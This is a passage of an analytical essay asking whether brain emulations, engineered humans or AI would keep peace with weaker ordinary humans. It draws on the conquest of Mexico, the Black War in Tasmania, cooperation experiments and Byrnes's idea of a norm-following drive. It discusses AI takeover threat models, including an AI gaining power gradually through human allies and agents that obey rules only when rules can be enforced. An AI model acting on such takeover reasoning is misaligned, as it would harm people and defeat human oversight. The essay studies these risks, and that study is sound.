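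Embryo selection preserves ordinary human motives better than editing does. An embryo chosen from ten is one that the couple could have had without any help, whereas editing hundreds of variants at once would produce a combination that no human has ever had. One reader compared genes to the settings that control how a neural network learns. If a setting is a little too low, each edit that raises it looks beneficial when studied alone, but fifty such edits together could push it far too high. Nobody knows how a person with such a brain would feel guilt or affection. We can therefore be more confident that engineered humans would keep ordinary human motives after small gains in ability than after gains large enough to give them overwhelming power.

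Once parents can choose their children's personalities, they might also choose badly. Anomaly distinguishes picking the child who will have the best life from picking the child who will do the most good for others. A slightly ruthless child might do well in business, but if most parents made that choice, everyone would live among more ruthless people. GeneSmith doubted that many parents would want to raise a psychopath, or that psychopathy would give the child an advantage. Far more parents might accept a child who was a bit more competitive and a bit less sympathetic than average. Critics also worried that many of the people most eager to use the technology would be seeking power.

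AI developers can shape a system's motives using methods that no decent society would use on children. They can put the system through thousands of staged tests, retrain it without its consent and delete the versions that misbehave. A critic in the thread argued that using these methods on people would amount to brainwashing, and concluded that AI would be easier to align than engineered humans. A supporter answered that most people turn out nice without anyone controlling them, and that control would fail on both very intelligent people and very intelligent AI.

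As the critic says, developers have much more power over an AI system than parents have over a child, but parents have much less to accomplish. Billions of people have grown up to live peacefully with their neighbours after an ordinary childhood, whereas developers have not yet used their tools on an AI system strong enough to defeat them.

### Do smarter people cooperate more?

Experiments with the prisoner's dilemma offer some evidence about intelligence and cooperation. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate without knowing what the other will do. Suppose each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets $5. A selfish player who expects to play only once should refuse to cooperate, since refusing pays more whatever the other player does.

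Playing repeatedly can change this. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *q* of another, and that each player cooperates until the other fails to, and never again afterwards. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − *q*) on average. Cheating now is worth 5 today and 1 in each later round, or 5 + *q*/(1 − *q*). Cooperation therefore pays at least as well if

3/(1 − *q*) ≥ 5 + *q*/(1 − *q*)

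which simplifies to *q* ≥ 1/2. A player has to look past the extra $2 available today to see this, and intelligence might help.

*Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?* (2008), by the economist Garett Jones, compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities over more than four decades. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, a college entrance test. But students at selective universities differ from others in many ways besides intelligence. They may, for example, be richer or more likely to know the people they are playing with.

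Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos reduced this problem in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019). They tested volunteers' intelligence and had high and low scorers play repeated games in separate groups that were otherwise very similar. With experience, the high-scoring groups cooperated much more than the low-scoring ones. The effect was strong where players had to weigh a gain now against a larger loss later. When they grouped players by agreeableness or conscientiousness instead, those traits affected cooperation only temporarily.

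These results give some support to Barnett's second premise, because they suggest that intelligent people cooperate partly by recognising what they would lose otherwise. But the same calculation can favour an attack when the players are unequal. Suppose one player is so strong that she would still get $2.90 a round if cooperation broke down, perhaps because she could do nearly everything herself. For her, cooperation pays only if

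3/(1 − *q*) ≥ 5 + 2.9*q*/(1 − *q*)

or *q* ≥ 0.95. She would need to be about 95 percent sure of another round, whereas 50 percent was enough before. A more intelligent player would be better at noticing this too.

The players in these studies were also close to equals. They all came from the present human range, and none could take another player's winnings or stop anyone from playing. The experiments are a reason to expect engineered humans to cooperate well with each other, which could help them keep the peace with everyone else if they valued peace, or make them a more effective coalition if they didn't.

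### Growing up among ordinary humans

Engineered humans would gain power slowly. A reply to *New cause area human intelligence amplification* notes that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. Becoming a general or a head of government usually takes even longer. If 1 percent of the roughly 130 million babies born each year were engineered, after forty years there would be about 26 million engineered adults, or roughly 0.4 percent of the world's adults. They might hold far more than 0.4 percent of the important jobs, but other people would have known about them for decades.

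Some technologies could make each generation's gain larger. Anomaly expects scientists to learn to turn ordinary body cells into eggs, which would let parents choose from many more embryos. On the assumptions behind Nucleus's figures, the best of a thousand embryos would have an average advantage of about 15 points, so a gain of 45 points would take three generations. If scientists could also make eggs and sperm from the cells of embryos, they could produce several generations of embryos in a laboratory before any child was born. A reader of *How to make superbabies* feared that videos of extraordinary six-year-olds would start an international race to produce more of them, but children born through any of these methods would still take the usual time to grow up.

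Those years would give governments time to adjust and show people what the children were like. The critics' warning about powerless people applies to children too, since a kind child may become cruel once she has power. Still, few six-year-olds could hide their character from their parents for twelve years. As adults they would gain power gradually, so others could see how they treated their first employees before trusting them with an army. If one of them turned out badly, there would not be a million copies of him, as there could be of a brain emulation.

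The first generation of engineered humans would all be children of ordinary people. This makes the pre-emptive strike that Annas and colleagues feared much less likely, because parents and grandparents, many of them rich and influential, would fight to protect the children. If the engineered humans attacked, they would threaten their own parents and any siblings who had not been engineered. These ties would last longer than those between fast emulations and ordinary humans, since engineered humans would talk, age and die at about the same pace as everyone else.

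Intermarriage would also blur the boundary between engineered and ordinary humans. If the gains were additive, a parent with a 40-point genetic advantage and an ordinary parent would have children with an advantage of about 20 points on average. If those children also had children with ordinary people, the grandchildren's advantage would average about 10. Engineered humans could remain a separate group only by mostly marrying each other, as Silver expected the GenRich to do. Some would, since people often marry people with similar education. But even moderate intermarriage would give many ordinary families engineered relatives.

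Engineered humans would also have countries, religions and employers, and most of these would include ordinary humans. If two countries went to war, both sides would probably have engineered officers. Higher intelligence might make that war worse, but it would not be a war between engineered and ordinary humans.

The main exception would be engineered children whom a government raised apart from everyone else. The government could have surrogate mothers carry ten thousand highly edited embryos, bring up the children in military schools and teach them that they were born to rule. They would still have human brains, but no ordinary parents to love and few loyalties outside the group. Like the emulation clans that Shulman describes, they might trust each other much more than they trusted outsiders. But they would take about twenty years to grow up, and other countries could discover the programme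 in that time. Members of the group could also still disagree or change sides.

Premise 1 is therefore more convincing for engineered humans than for emulations, and more convincing for either than the prediction of peace is for AI. Slow growth, a family childhood and divided loyalties would all make a violent takeover less likely, although ordinary humans could still lose influence peacefully over several generations. Some of this protection would come from self-interest. Engineered humans would live in the same towns as everyone else and depend on the same hospitals, banks and courts, so a war would do them great harm. An AI system that depended on these institutions could have the same reason to avoid war. But an engineered woman would also lose her parents in a war against ordinary humans, and she would mind that only because she loved them.

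## How have stronger human groups treated weaker ones?

People who expect peace with emulations and engineered humans tend to think of neighbours and relatives, while pessimists think of colonial armies. The people in both kinds of example have ordinary human motives, so the examples test how well those motives protect the weak when power is very unequal.

### The Spanish in Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000 inhabitants, and the empire had millions. Cortés took the emperor hostage, had to flee the city in 1520, and returned the next May with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. The city fell in August 1521.

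The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used this story in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) to argue that an AI would not need godlike technology to take over the world. He also cited Francisco Pizarro, who attacked the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand European troops. All three men depended on local allies, and their weapons were better than their opponents', but not hugely so. Kokotajlo thinks they also had more experience of this sort of conquest.

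Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021) points out that fewer than 1 percent of the city's attackers were Spaniards, and that most were Aztec subjects. When the siege ended, two native city-states were poised to take over the region, and the thousand Spaniards were far from controlling it. Campaigns in and around the old empire continued for another 26 years. Kokotajlo wrote that Cortés ruled the region two years after invading it, which is much too fast.

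That correction makes Mexico a worse precedent for a sudden takeover, but it fits Kokotajlo's point about allies. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described conquest as persuading people to obey you, with each victory bringing in allies for the next fight. An AI could likewise start small, with human supporters.

Barnett was among the readers who objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) reports that smallpox killed 5 million to 8 million people in Mexico in 1519 and 1520. A commenter on the forum version of Kokotajlo's essay added that immunity to Old World diseases protected African states from European conquest until the late nineteenth century, although many had technology no better than the Aztecs'. Kokotajlo first conceded that his conclusion might hold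 only in times of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three long history books. Afonso is his best counterexample to the disease explanation, since no plague helped him. But Afonso wanted only ports, which are much easier to hold than an empire.

Epidemics killed far more people than the fighting did. Acuna-Soto and colleagues estimate that they killed another 5 million to 15 million people between 1545 and 1548, and 2 million or more between 1576 and 1578. They suspect that a native virus caused the later epidemics and that drought made them worse. By the early 1620s only about 730,000 native people remained, according to the Royal Society of Canada's *Columbus and Pandemic Contagion*. Estimates of the population before the Spanish arrived range from 4.5 million to 25.2 million, so the population fell by 84 to 97 percent.

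The conquerors still bear some responsibility for these deaths. Under the encomienda system, Spaniards held native people as virtual slaves, fed them badly and overworked them on farms and in mines, which probably left them more vulnerable to infection. *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest* (Livi-Bacci, 2006) argues that disease alone can't explain why some peoples fared so much worse than others. The Taíno of the Caribbean were close to extinction before the first smallpox epidemic reached them in 1518, while the Guaraní of Paraguay flourished despite repeated epidemics.

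The Spaniards wanted labour and tribute from native people, so they had a selfish reason to keep them alive, but this did little to protect them. When a group's work is valuable, others may trade with its members or enslave them.

The people of Tlaxcala, Cortés's most important allies, were treated better than their neighbours but worse than they had expected. They fought the Spaniards first, then joined them and supplied tens of thousands of warriors. Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021) explains that native empires usually collected tribute and left local politics alone, so the allies expected something similar from Spain. Spain imposed direct rule instead, which Kokotajlo notes violated treaties the Spaniards had signed. Tlaxcala spent the rest of the century arguing for partial autonomy, and sent a historian to Spain to present its case to the king. Tlaxcala faced a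 commitment problem, because the Spaniards needed its help much more in 1521 than they did a generation later.

### The British in Tasmania

Before Britain settled Tasmania in 1803, up to 15,000 Aboriginal people lived there, according to the National Museum of Australia's *The Black Line*. Fewer than 2,000 remained by about 1818, after disease, violence and the abduction of women and children. The colony began with fewer than 3,000 people in a few small outposts, and conflict was infrequent for the first decade or more. By 1830 there were about 23,500 colonists, and they had moved nearly a million sheep onto Aboriginal hunting grounds.

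The Black War in Tasmania lasted from 1824 to 1831. The Conversation's *Tasmania's Black War* reports that 223 colonists died. Records document 306 killings of Aboriginal people, and the true number might be about double that. The University of Newcastle's *Noted works* (2014) cites the historian Nicholas Clements's estimate that colonists killed more than 600 of the 1,000 Aboriginal people in the war zone. About 200 survived. As in Mexico, most of the original population probably died from disease and the general upheaval rather than from direct killing by colonists.

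The winners also lost lives and money. Relative to population, colonists died at two and a half times the annual rate of Australians in the Second World War. In 1830 the governor, George Arthur, sent out the "Black Line", a chain of more than 2,200 men who were supposed to drive the remaining Aboriginal people onto a peninsula. About a tenth of the colony's people took part, and the operation cost about half of that year's revenue. The men captured two people and killed two. The authorities thought they might be facing a few thousand opponents, but there were probably fewer than 300.

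The bargaining model implies that, with losses this large, both sides would have preferred some deal to the war. But the colonists' numbers were growing so fast that they would soon have pushed against any boundary. Arthur also couldn't guarantee that the colonists would keep a deal. His 1830 proclamation implied that black and white killers would hang alike, but white people seldom received proper punishment. When a stockman abducted a woman, other families suffered the reprisals. A treaty with a government of emulations would have the same weakness if the government couldn't control its members.

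Most of the survivors negotiated a surrender, and the colony moved them to Flinders Island. Disease and malnutrition killed most of them there within a few years, and by 1847 only 40 were left.

### Can a group be too weak to be worth attacking?

Barnett argues that a weaker group is easier to eliminate but less worth eliminating, as with hunter-gatherers today. This argument works only if the group's possessions shrink along with its ability to defend them. Suppose a group holds land worth 100 to a stronger neighbour, and conquering the group would cost 120, so the neighbour leaves it alone. Then an epidemic kills nine in ten of its people, and the cost of conquest falls to 12. If the survivors have retreated to a tenth of the land, their territory is worth only 10 and they are still safe. But if they still hold all the land, the neighbour gains 88 by attacking.

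Tasmania was closer to the second case. Its people were hunter-gatherers, and settlers could raise sheep there just as well after most of the Tasmanians had died. Barnett's example also suffers from survivorship bias. Farmers and herders took most of the good land long ago, so the remaining hunter-gatherers are disproportionately those who lived on land few others wanted.

Some weaker groups are safe even though they are almost defenceless. India forbids outsiders to land on North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants live by hunting and fishing and drive visitors away. When they killed an American missionary in 2018, India did not retaliate. As with Iceland, the losses from war are too small to explain this restraint. Either the island has nothing India wants enough to take it, or Indians think taking it would be wrong. The second explanation would count against Barnett's view that peace comes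 mainly from the losses war would cause.

### Would humans fare like wild animals?

People kill many wild animals without any quarrel with them, by clearing forests and building roads. Barnett accepts that AIs might harm humans in this way, but gives three reasons to expect better:

1. Humans can negotiate, trade and make agreements, even if they no longer contribute much to the economy.
2. AIs may adopt norms against harming less capable agents, because newer AIs will one day surpass them too.
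3. Humans may be able to keep up by enhancing themselves or uploading their minds.

Negotiation helps a group that has something to offer and some way to make the other side keep its promises. The Aboriginal Tasmanians could negotiate, but this did not save them, and the colonial government sent them to Flinders Island after they surrendered. They also suffered much as wild animals do, because the settlers' sheep disrupted their food and water whether or not the owners meant any harm.

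Enhancement could help people who chose it and could afford it, but it would do little for those who remained unenhanced. An AI that wanted their land would have no reason to wait for them to catch up.

Barnett's second reason resembles Hanson's point about retirement, since workers protect pensioners partly because they expect to become pensioners themselves. An AI would have a similar reason only if it expected to become weak and expected stronger AIs to keep the rule. Today's systems could reasonably expect newer ones to surpass them within months, but a system that could keep upgrading itself might not. A rule that protected outdated AIs might still not cover humans, just as a country can look after its own pensioners without supporting anyone else's. Byrnes replied that if AIs don't care about norms for their own sake, someone would have to impose such a rule by force, even on the enforcers.

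### Pensioners and landlords

In the thread under Leong's post, Wei Dai argued that society would have little incentive to protect humans once they consumed much more than they produced. He cited landlords after communist takeovers as an example of an unproductive class that others killed or dispossessed.

Landlords and pensioners both live largely on other people's work, but their positions differ. Almost every family includes a pensioner or will one day, whereas few peasants had a landlord in the family or expected to become one. Pensioners can also vote. Landlords owned valuable land that a new government could hand out to its supporters. They had relied on courts and police to protect their property, and lost that protection when the revolutionaries took over the state.

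Dispossession need not involve killing. After the Second World War, the American occupation pushed through a reform that took most of Japanese landlords' land. The Japanese government paid them, but inflation soon made the payments nearly worthless. The landlords survived, but they lost much of their wealth and influence.

In an AI economy, ordinary humans living on investments would resemble landlords more than pensioners, because they would own a great deal and no AI would expect to become one of them. They would resemble pensioners more closely if the stronger group were engineered humans, who would grow old themselves and, in many cases, have ordinary parents already drawing pensions. Emulations fall in between, because they might expect to retire, as Hanson predicts, but not to become biological humans again.

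### Small states and outside protectors

For two centuries before it joined Cortés, Tlaxcala was an independent enclave inside the Aztec empire. Indigenous Mexico's *Indigenous Tlaxcala* notes that some historians think the Aztecs could have overwhelmed it without much difficulty. Though independent, the Tlaxcalans endured almost continuous warfare for many decades.

Small states today are usually much safer, partly because an invader has to consider that other countries may defend them. Iraq overran Kuwait within two days in 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out the following year. Humans facing AI would have outside protectors only if some powerful AI systems took their side. Ordinary humans facing engineered humans would have many allies among them, since the engineered humans' loyalties would be divided between countries and families.

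### Are wars becoming rarer?

Barnett's claim that war is the exception also draws on the relative peace of the present. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research group, recorded about 244,600 deaths from organised violence worldwide in 2025, up from 187,000 in 2024, according to WKNO's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026). The 2025 total is about 3 deaths for every 100,000 people alive, a tiny fraction of humanity.

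Armed conflict has worsened recently, however. The program counted 65 conflicts involving at least one government in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record. *Conflicts Between States Highest Level Since World War II*, Homeland Security News Wire's summary of a Peace Research Institute Oslo report, says every year since 2013 has been more violent than nearly every earlier year since the Cold War. Conflicts involving governments killed more people in the last five years than in the 20 years before 2021, according to Expresso das Ilhas' *Desde a Segunda Guerra Mundial que não havia tantos conflitos armados* (2026). These figures leave out the many people who die because fighting has destroyed hospitals or cut off food.

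Researchers disagree about the longer trend. Optimists such as the psychologist Steven Pinker point out that the world wars and many earlier periods were much deadlier, relative to population, than recent decades. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Aaron Clauset reply that very large wars are so rare that a long gap between them could be luck. For example, if world wars broke out at random once a century on average, there would be about a 45 percent chance of going 81 years without one, as the world has since 1945. The figures therefore support Barnett's modest claim that most people live in peace at any given time, but they don't establish that the risk of a catastrophic war has fallen.

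Total deaths also combine wars between armed opponents with massacres of people who can't fight back. The Uppsala researchers count the deliberate killing of civilians by governments and organised groups separately, as "one-sided violence". Gunnarsson reports in *UCDP* (2026) that it killed around 76,500 people in 2025, more than five times as many as the year before. Most died in Sudan, where a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, killed about 60,000 people in El Fasher in the last week of October. Civilians in a captured city can inflict few losses on their attackers, so the bargaining model gives little reason to expect that they will be spared.

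### What separated the peaceful cases from the violent ones

| Weaker group | What the stronger side could gain | What protected the weaker group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native people of central Mexico | Labour and tribute | Very little | Forced labour and mass death |
| Tlaxcala after 1521 | Soldiers and tribute | Its value as an ally | Some autonomy |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | Grazing land | Equality on paper | Near destruction |
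| Landlords under communism | Farmland | Nothing, once the state changed hands | Dispossession, often death |
| Pensioners | Savings and pensions | Votes, families and shared law | Support |
| North Sentinel Islanders | A small island | Indian law | Left alone |

We can't use these few well-known cases to estimate how often strong groups attack weak ones. But in these cases, valuable land or labour made violence more likely, especially when the stronger side could take it without the owners' cooperation. Shared law helped when the people enforcing it had their own reasons to do so. Almost every voter supports pensioners, but nobody was willing to enforce the Tasmanians' legal equality.

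Trade helped Tlaxcala while it had something the Spaniards couldn't easily get elsewhere. Kinship makes violence harder, but sharing a country and language often doesn't prevent it. In 2025, 57 of the 65 conflicts were within countries. A reader of Barnett's essay gave the more hopeful example of Europe after its wars of religion, when people with fundamentally different beliefs learned to live together under guarantees of religious liberty. But neither side was overwhelmingly stronger.

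Premise 1 predicts that emulations and engineered humans would mostly trade and compromise. Their being human is not enough to support that prediction, because British colonists in Tasmania waged war on the Aboriginal people there despite their shared humanity. Their being stronger is not enough to refute it either, since nobody invades North Sentinel Island, even though many countries are far more powerful than its inhabitants.

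Engineered humans would have most of the conditions that kept the peace between stronger and weaker groups. Conquerors and settlers usually came from elsewhere and had no relatives among the people they found, whereas engineered humans would grow up in ordinary families and need no separate territory. The colonial cases are therefore a poor guide to how they would behave, though they could still exploit everyone else, as upper classes often have.

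The colonial cases are a better guide to emulations. A growing population of emulations would need land and energy for its computers, and after a while it might need nothing that ordinary humans produce. The Tasmanian colony took 27 years to grow about eightfold. At Hanson's rate of one doubling a month, emulations would do that in three months. There was little conflict while the colony was small, before the colonists wanted the rest of the island. A few peaceful years with the first emulations would therefore be weak evidence about what they would do once they wanted the land where other people live.

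## Is it shared human motives that keep people peaceful?

Barnett's second premise is that emulations and engineered humans would keep the peace mainly because they would lose too much in a war, not because they share human values. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain algorithms and AI safety, disputed this in December 2024 in the comments on Barnett's essay about granting AIs legal freedoms. He thinks human peace depends on a motive so common that we hardly notice it.

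Byrnes said he never weighs the gains from a theft or a murder against the chance of getting caught, because the idea doesn't occur to him, and he bet that the same was true of Barnett. Neither of them had spent months looking for crimes they could get away with, the way they had spent months learning about AI or economics. Byrnes concluded that Barnett had no good basis for saying that profitable crimes are rare.

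His explanation is a norm-following drive, an innate motive to do what people we respect would approve of, independent of any reward or penalty. People with this drive wouldn't describe it that way, because the approved action just feels right to them.

### How the drive is supposed to work

Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, calls the underlying mechanism "Approval Reward". When Anna talks to her friend Zoe, Anna's brain produces a positive reward signal if Zoe seems pleased with her and a negative one if Zoe seems annoyed. Later, the same signals occur when Anna only imagines what Zoe would think. Anna can therefore feel proud of keeping a promise that nobody else knows about.

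Byrnes doesn't think ordinary rewards have this effect. He expects that if an engineer secretly rewarded a robot whenever she noticed it following a rule, the robot would come to want her to notice it following the rule, and would break the rule when she wasn't looking.

He traces the mechanism to a few hypothetical groups of cells in the hypothalamus, deep in the brain. The motive itself has wider support. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes psychological mechanisms by which people learn the rules around them, obey them and punish those who don't. The psychologist Daniel Sznycer, quoted by Estrada, calls pride an internal reward that motivates people to do things that make others value them. Neither source measures how much peace depends on this motive.

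### Reversing the proportions

Byrnes estimates that about 99 percent of people have the drive, and that most of the rest are sociopaths. People with the drive also spend their own time and money exposing and punishing those without it. This makes it possible, though still hard, for a country to have mostly honest police officers, judges, soldiers and tax inspectors.

Suppose that stealing from a public fund takes five officials, and that each would join only if he lacked the drive. If 1 percent of people lack it and the officials are a random sample, the chance that all five lack it is one in ten billion. If 99 percent lack it, the chance is about 95 percent. Real conspirators choose each other, so the first figure is much too low, but requiring five officials to cooperate could still work well as a safeguard in the first population and easily be useless in the second.

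Byrnes thinks people would then have to treat everyone as a potential thief, including whoever was guarding against thieves. Some cryptocurrency developers already design systems on this assumption. He says they have achieved little outside their own software, and have trouble even establishing what happened in the real world for a betting market. He thinks running a whole economy this way would be hopeless.

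He also points out that a good constitution alone can't turn a corrupt country into Switzerland, which is good evidence that laws aren't enough. But if 99 percent of people everywhere have the drive, the drive can't explain why Switzerland is less corrupt than other countries. The difference has to come from something else, such as culture, and that explanation is closer to Barnett's view.

### Barnett's reply

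Barnett replied that people rarely look for ways to harm others because such strategies usually fail, since norms and institutions have evolved to punish them. If fraud reliably made people rich, others would imitate the fraudsters until fraud became normal. He gave the example of students, many of whom cheat with ChatGPT because it works, even though it is immoral. He expects schools to respond with measures such as supervised work.

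The example shows that the drive often doesn't stop people from breaking a rule when breaking it is easy and useful. But students may cheat partly because their friends don't mind. Few of them would poison a rival before an exam, even if they were sure of getting away with it.

Barnett also thinks Byrnes overestimates how much of our social behaviour is innate. In his view, innate motives are mostly basic and physical, such as preferring a room at 20 degrees to one at 10. Societies adopted property rights, contract law and banks through trial and error, because these helped people cooperate. People only later came to feel that they ought to respect property and honour contracts. He therefore expects rational AIs to adopt similar motives if they face similar problems in similar situations.

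Byrnes answered that the motive to follow cultural norms is itself innate. A child in Lyon learns French because the people around her speak it, but the family cat hears the same words and never learns to speak because it lacks the innate ability. Similarly, people could learn from their culture that contracts matter, and care about honouring them because of an innate drive. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* connects the two views by arguing that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that this is how norms begin to spread. If so, cultural evolution depends partly on people wanting approval.

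An AI that didn't care about approval could still learn the rules, since it would need to know what others punish. But a burglar can learn the law for the same reason and still break it when he expects to get away with it. Barnett's argument is a good reason to expect rational AIs to obey rules that someone can enforce, but a much weaker reason to expect them to obey when nobody can.

Few people look for good antisocial strategies, which also makes it hard to tell how often such strategies fail. Suppose one scheme in a thousand would bring a large profit at almost no risk. Someone who considers two schemes in a lifetime will almost certainly find none, while an agent that considers ten thousand will find about ten. Byrnes's evidence that such schemes exist is mostly anecdotal. He describes a former boss, in his view a sociopath, who took too much credit for other people's work and became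 head of research at a major American university.

### Would there be more wars without empathy?

Wei Dai and Barnett debated a similar question about empathy in the thread under Leong's post. Barnett didn't think empathy could explain why war has become less common. He suggested that greater wealth and trade might explain it, and that women's votes might have made governments less warlike, but he had little confidence in any of these explanations.

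Barnett added that if people's values did change, the cause was probably economic growth and globalisation. That would make human nature quite easy to reshape, and so perhaps more like AI than we tend to think. Dai agreed that human values might be this changeable, and said it scared him. Barnett's argument is a fair reason not to treat human motives as fixed, but it doesn't show that peace could survive without them.

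People had empathy in 1500 as well as today, so a better test would compare people with different motives who live under the same laws. Psychopathy, a combination of traits that includes callousness and a lack of guilt, allows a rough comparison.

### Evidence from psychopathy

*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 15 studies covering 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5 percent were psychopaths. With the strictest widely used test, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, the estimate was 1.2 percent. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* cites figures of up to 21 percent for some groups. Byrnes's 1 percent therefore fits a strict definition, but even by the broader 4.5 percent estimate, the great majority of adults are not psychopaths.

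Psychopaths are much more common in prison than outside it. Surveys by Coid and colleagues in 2009 found psychopathy in about 0.6 percent of adults in British households and 7.7 percent of male prisoners in England and Wales. The comparison is rough, because the surveys used different versions of the test and the household figure includes women. The test also counts past antisocial behaviour, so its scores are partly linked to crime by definition.

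Violent crime is also heavily concentrated among a few people. Falk and colleagues (2014), in *The 1% of the population accountable for 63% of all violent crime convictions*, studied the records of about 2.4 million people in Sweden. They didn't measure psychopathy, but found that personality disorders were more common among the repeat offenders who made up the 1 percent. A small minority can apparently do a lot of harm even when nearly everyone else wants to stop them.

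But most psychopaths are not in prison. If 1.2 percent of the roughly 48 million adults in England and Wales are psychopaths, there are nearly 600,000 of them, while the prisons hold fewer than 90,000 people in total. This supports Barnett, because it suggests that self-interest keeps many people without much conscience out of serious trouble. However, these psychopaths live among neighbours, employers and police officers who mostly have a conscience, and nobody has observed a country where most people lack one.

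Psychopathic traits also seem to make people's cooperation depend more on how valuable the other person is to them. In *The strategy of psychopathy* (Gervais et al., 2013), groups of three students who didn't know each other talked for ten minutes. Each student then played one round of the prisoner's dilemma with each of the others. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to cheat partners who had interrupted them or with whom they had little in common. The researchers concluded that people with these traits exploit relationships that have little value to them. These were ordinary students and the stakes were small, but the result is a warning for ordinary humans who might one day have little to offer.

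### Honesty when nobody can check

Experiments with private dice rolls measure how people behave when they have practically no chance of being punished. In *Lies in Disguise* (2013), Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi asked Swiss students to roll a die in private and report the number. Students who reported one to five earned that many francs, and those who reported six earned nothing. Nobody could tell whether a particular student had lied.

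Only 6.4 percent reported a six. If honest students roll a six one time in six, and nobody lies in order to earn nothing, the share of honest students is

6 × 6.4% ≈ 38%

About 35 percent reported a five, roughly twice the share expected by chance, which implies that about a fifth of the students lied to get the maximum. Others apparently lied by claiming a four, which gave up a franc, perhaps to look less greedy, although nobody could have proved they lied. This fits Byrnes's idea that people care about approval even when no penalty is possible.

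*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 such studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. A wish to be honest combined with a wish to seem honest best explained the results. Fear of punishment can't explain them, so they are strong evidence that people have some motive to follow rules besides avoiding penalties, but they don't show that 99 percent of people will follow a rule when they would gain by breaking it.

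People also behave honestly outside the laboratory. For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at reception desks in 40 countries. Staff contacted the owner of 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those containing about $13. In the three countries where the researchers also tried about $94, the rate rose to 72 percent. Selfish staff would have had more reason to keep the wallets with more money. But the amounts were small, and people who return them might not give up something much more valuable, such as control of a country.

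The strength of these motives depends heavily on culture. Gächter and Schulz (2016), in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, repeated the dice experiment with young people in 23 countries. Participants claimed more money in countries with more corruption, tax evasion and political fraud, but in every country they lied less, on average, than they could have.

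How much people give also varies between societies. In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give a stranger, who has no say. Henrich and colleagues (2010) ran it in 15 societies, from hunter-gatherer groups to a town in Missouri. The average gift ranged from about a quarter to nearly half of the money, and people in societies that bought more of their food tended to give more.

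This variation supports Barnett's claim that people learn much of their social behaviour, and perhaps that they learn some of it from markets. But everyone in these societies had a human brain, and people in all of them gave something away. We would expect these results if people were innately willing to follow norms and learned most of those norms from each other. The results don't show what agents without that willingness would learn from a market.

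### Human motives can also cause violence

Human motives do not always favour peace. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes describes several ways sympathy can fail. People may not think about a victim, may regard him as unimportant, or may stop seeing him as a person. If they see him as an enemy, his suffering can feel good to them. When seeing others suffer is unpleasant, people have a motive to look away or to persuade themselves that the victims are fine.

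The norm-following drive has a similar weakness, because it makes people follow the norms of those they respect. If a settler's neighbours approve of driving other people off their land, the drive can push him to join in. Wars also require many ordinary people to risk their lives for a group, which psychopaths would be less likely to do. So although a country made up entirely of selfish people might have more fraud and murder, it might also struggle to raise an army.

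In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes also considers whether the drive could survive great differences in power. He worries that people may be honest partly because they can always imagine getting caught, and that an agent powerful enough to rule that out might lose the motive altogether. But he also feels uneasy about lying even to people who wouldn't mind, because he takes pride in being honest. He concludes that some motives of this kind can survive extreme power, but not automatically. Even faithful copies of decent people could therefore become less decent after gaining complete control over everyone else.

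### Emulations made only from psychopaths

We can test what explains the original prediction of peace by changing only the newcomers' motives. Suppose that every emulation is a copy of a psychopath, but that the emulations' computers, chance of winning a war and losses from fighting are the same as before. If premise 2 is right, we should still expect them to be about as peaceful.

Real psychopaths are often impulsive and easily bored, which could make them seem dangerous for reasons unrelated to their values. Byrnes attributes these traits to chronically low arousal rather than to missing social motives in *What's your take on why Approval Reward was selected for*. For a fair test, we should therefore imagine patient, careful psychopaths. If 1.2 percent of adults are psychopaths, there are nearly 70 million in the world, so a company could probably find a few hundred talented ones to copy.

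A reader who expects peace from ordinary emulations but an attack from psychopathic ones is relying at least partly on human motives to keep the peace. The size of the change matters. Suppose someone puts the chance of a violent takeover at 5 percent for ordinary emulations and 40 percent for psychopathic ones. The chance of peace falls from 95 to 60 percent, so most of the expected peace doesn't depend on conscience, and premise 2 is roughly right. But a takeover is eight times as likely. Barnett could correctly say that peace was still the more likely outcome, even if Byrnes was also right that removing the motives had made the world far more dangerous.

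Psychopathic emulations, however, might also have trouble trusting each other. Even copies of the same person might betray one another if each cared only about itself. They might then each steal from humans without uniting against them. Shulman's self-sacrificing superorganisms would be more dangerous because their members could trust each other. An attack on humanity therefore seems most likely from newcomers who are loyal to each other but indifferent to us.

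### Engineered humans without empathy or guilt

Suppose that a gene-editing error leaves a generation of highly intelligent children without empathy or guilt. They still grow up slowly, in ordinary families, and live in the same towns as everyone else. They wouldn't hesitate to harm their parents if they benefited, but a war could still kill them and destroy the hospitals they use.

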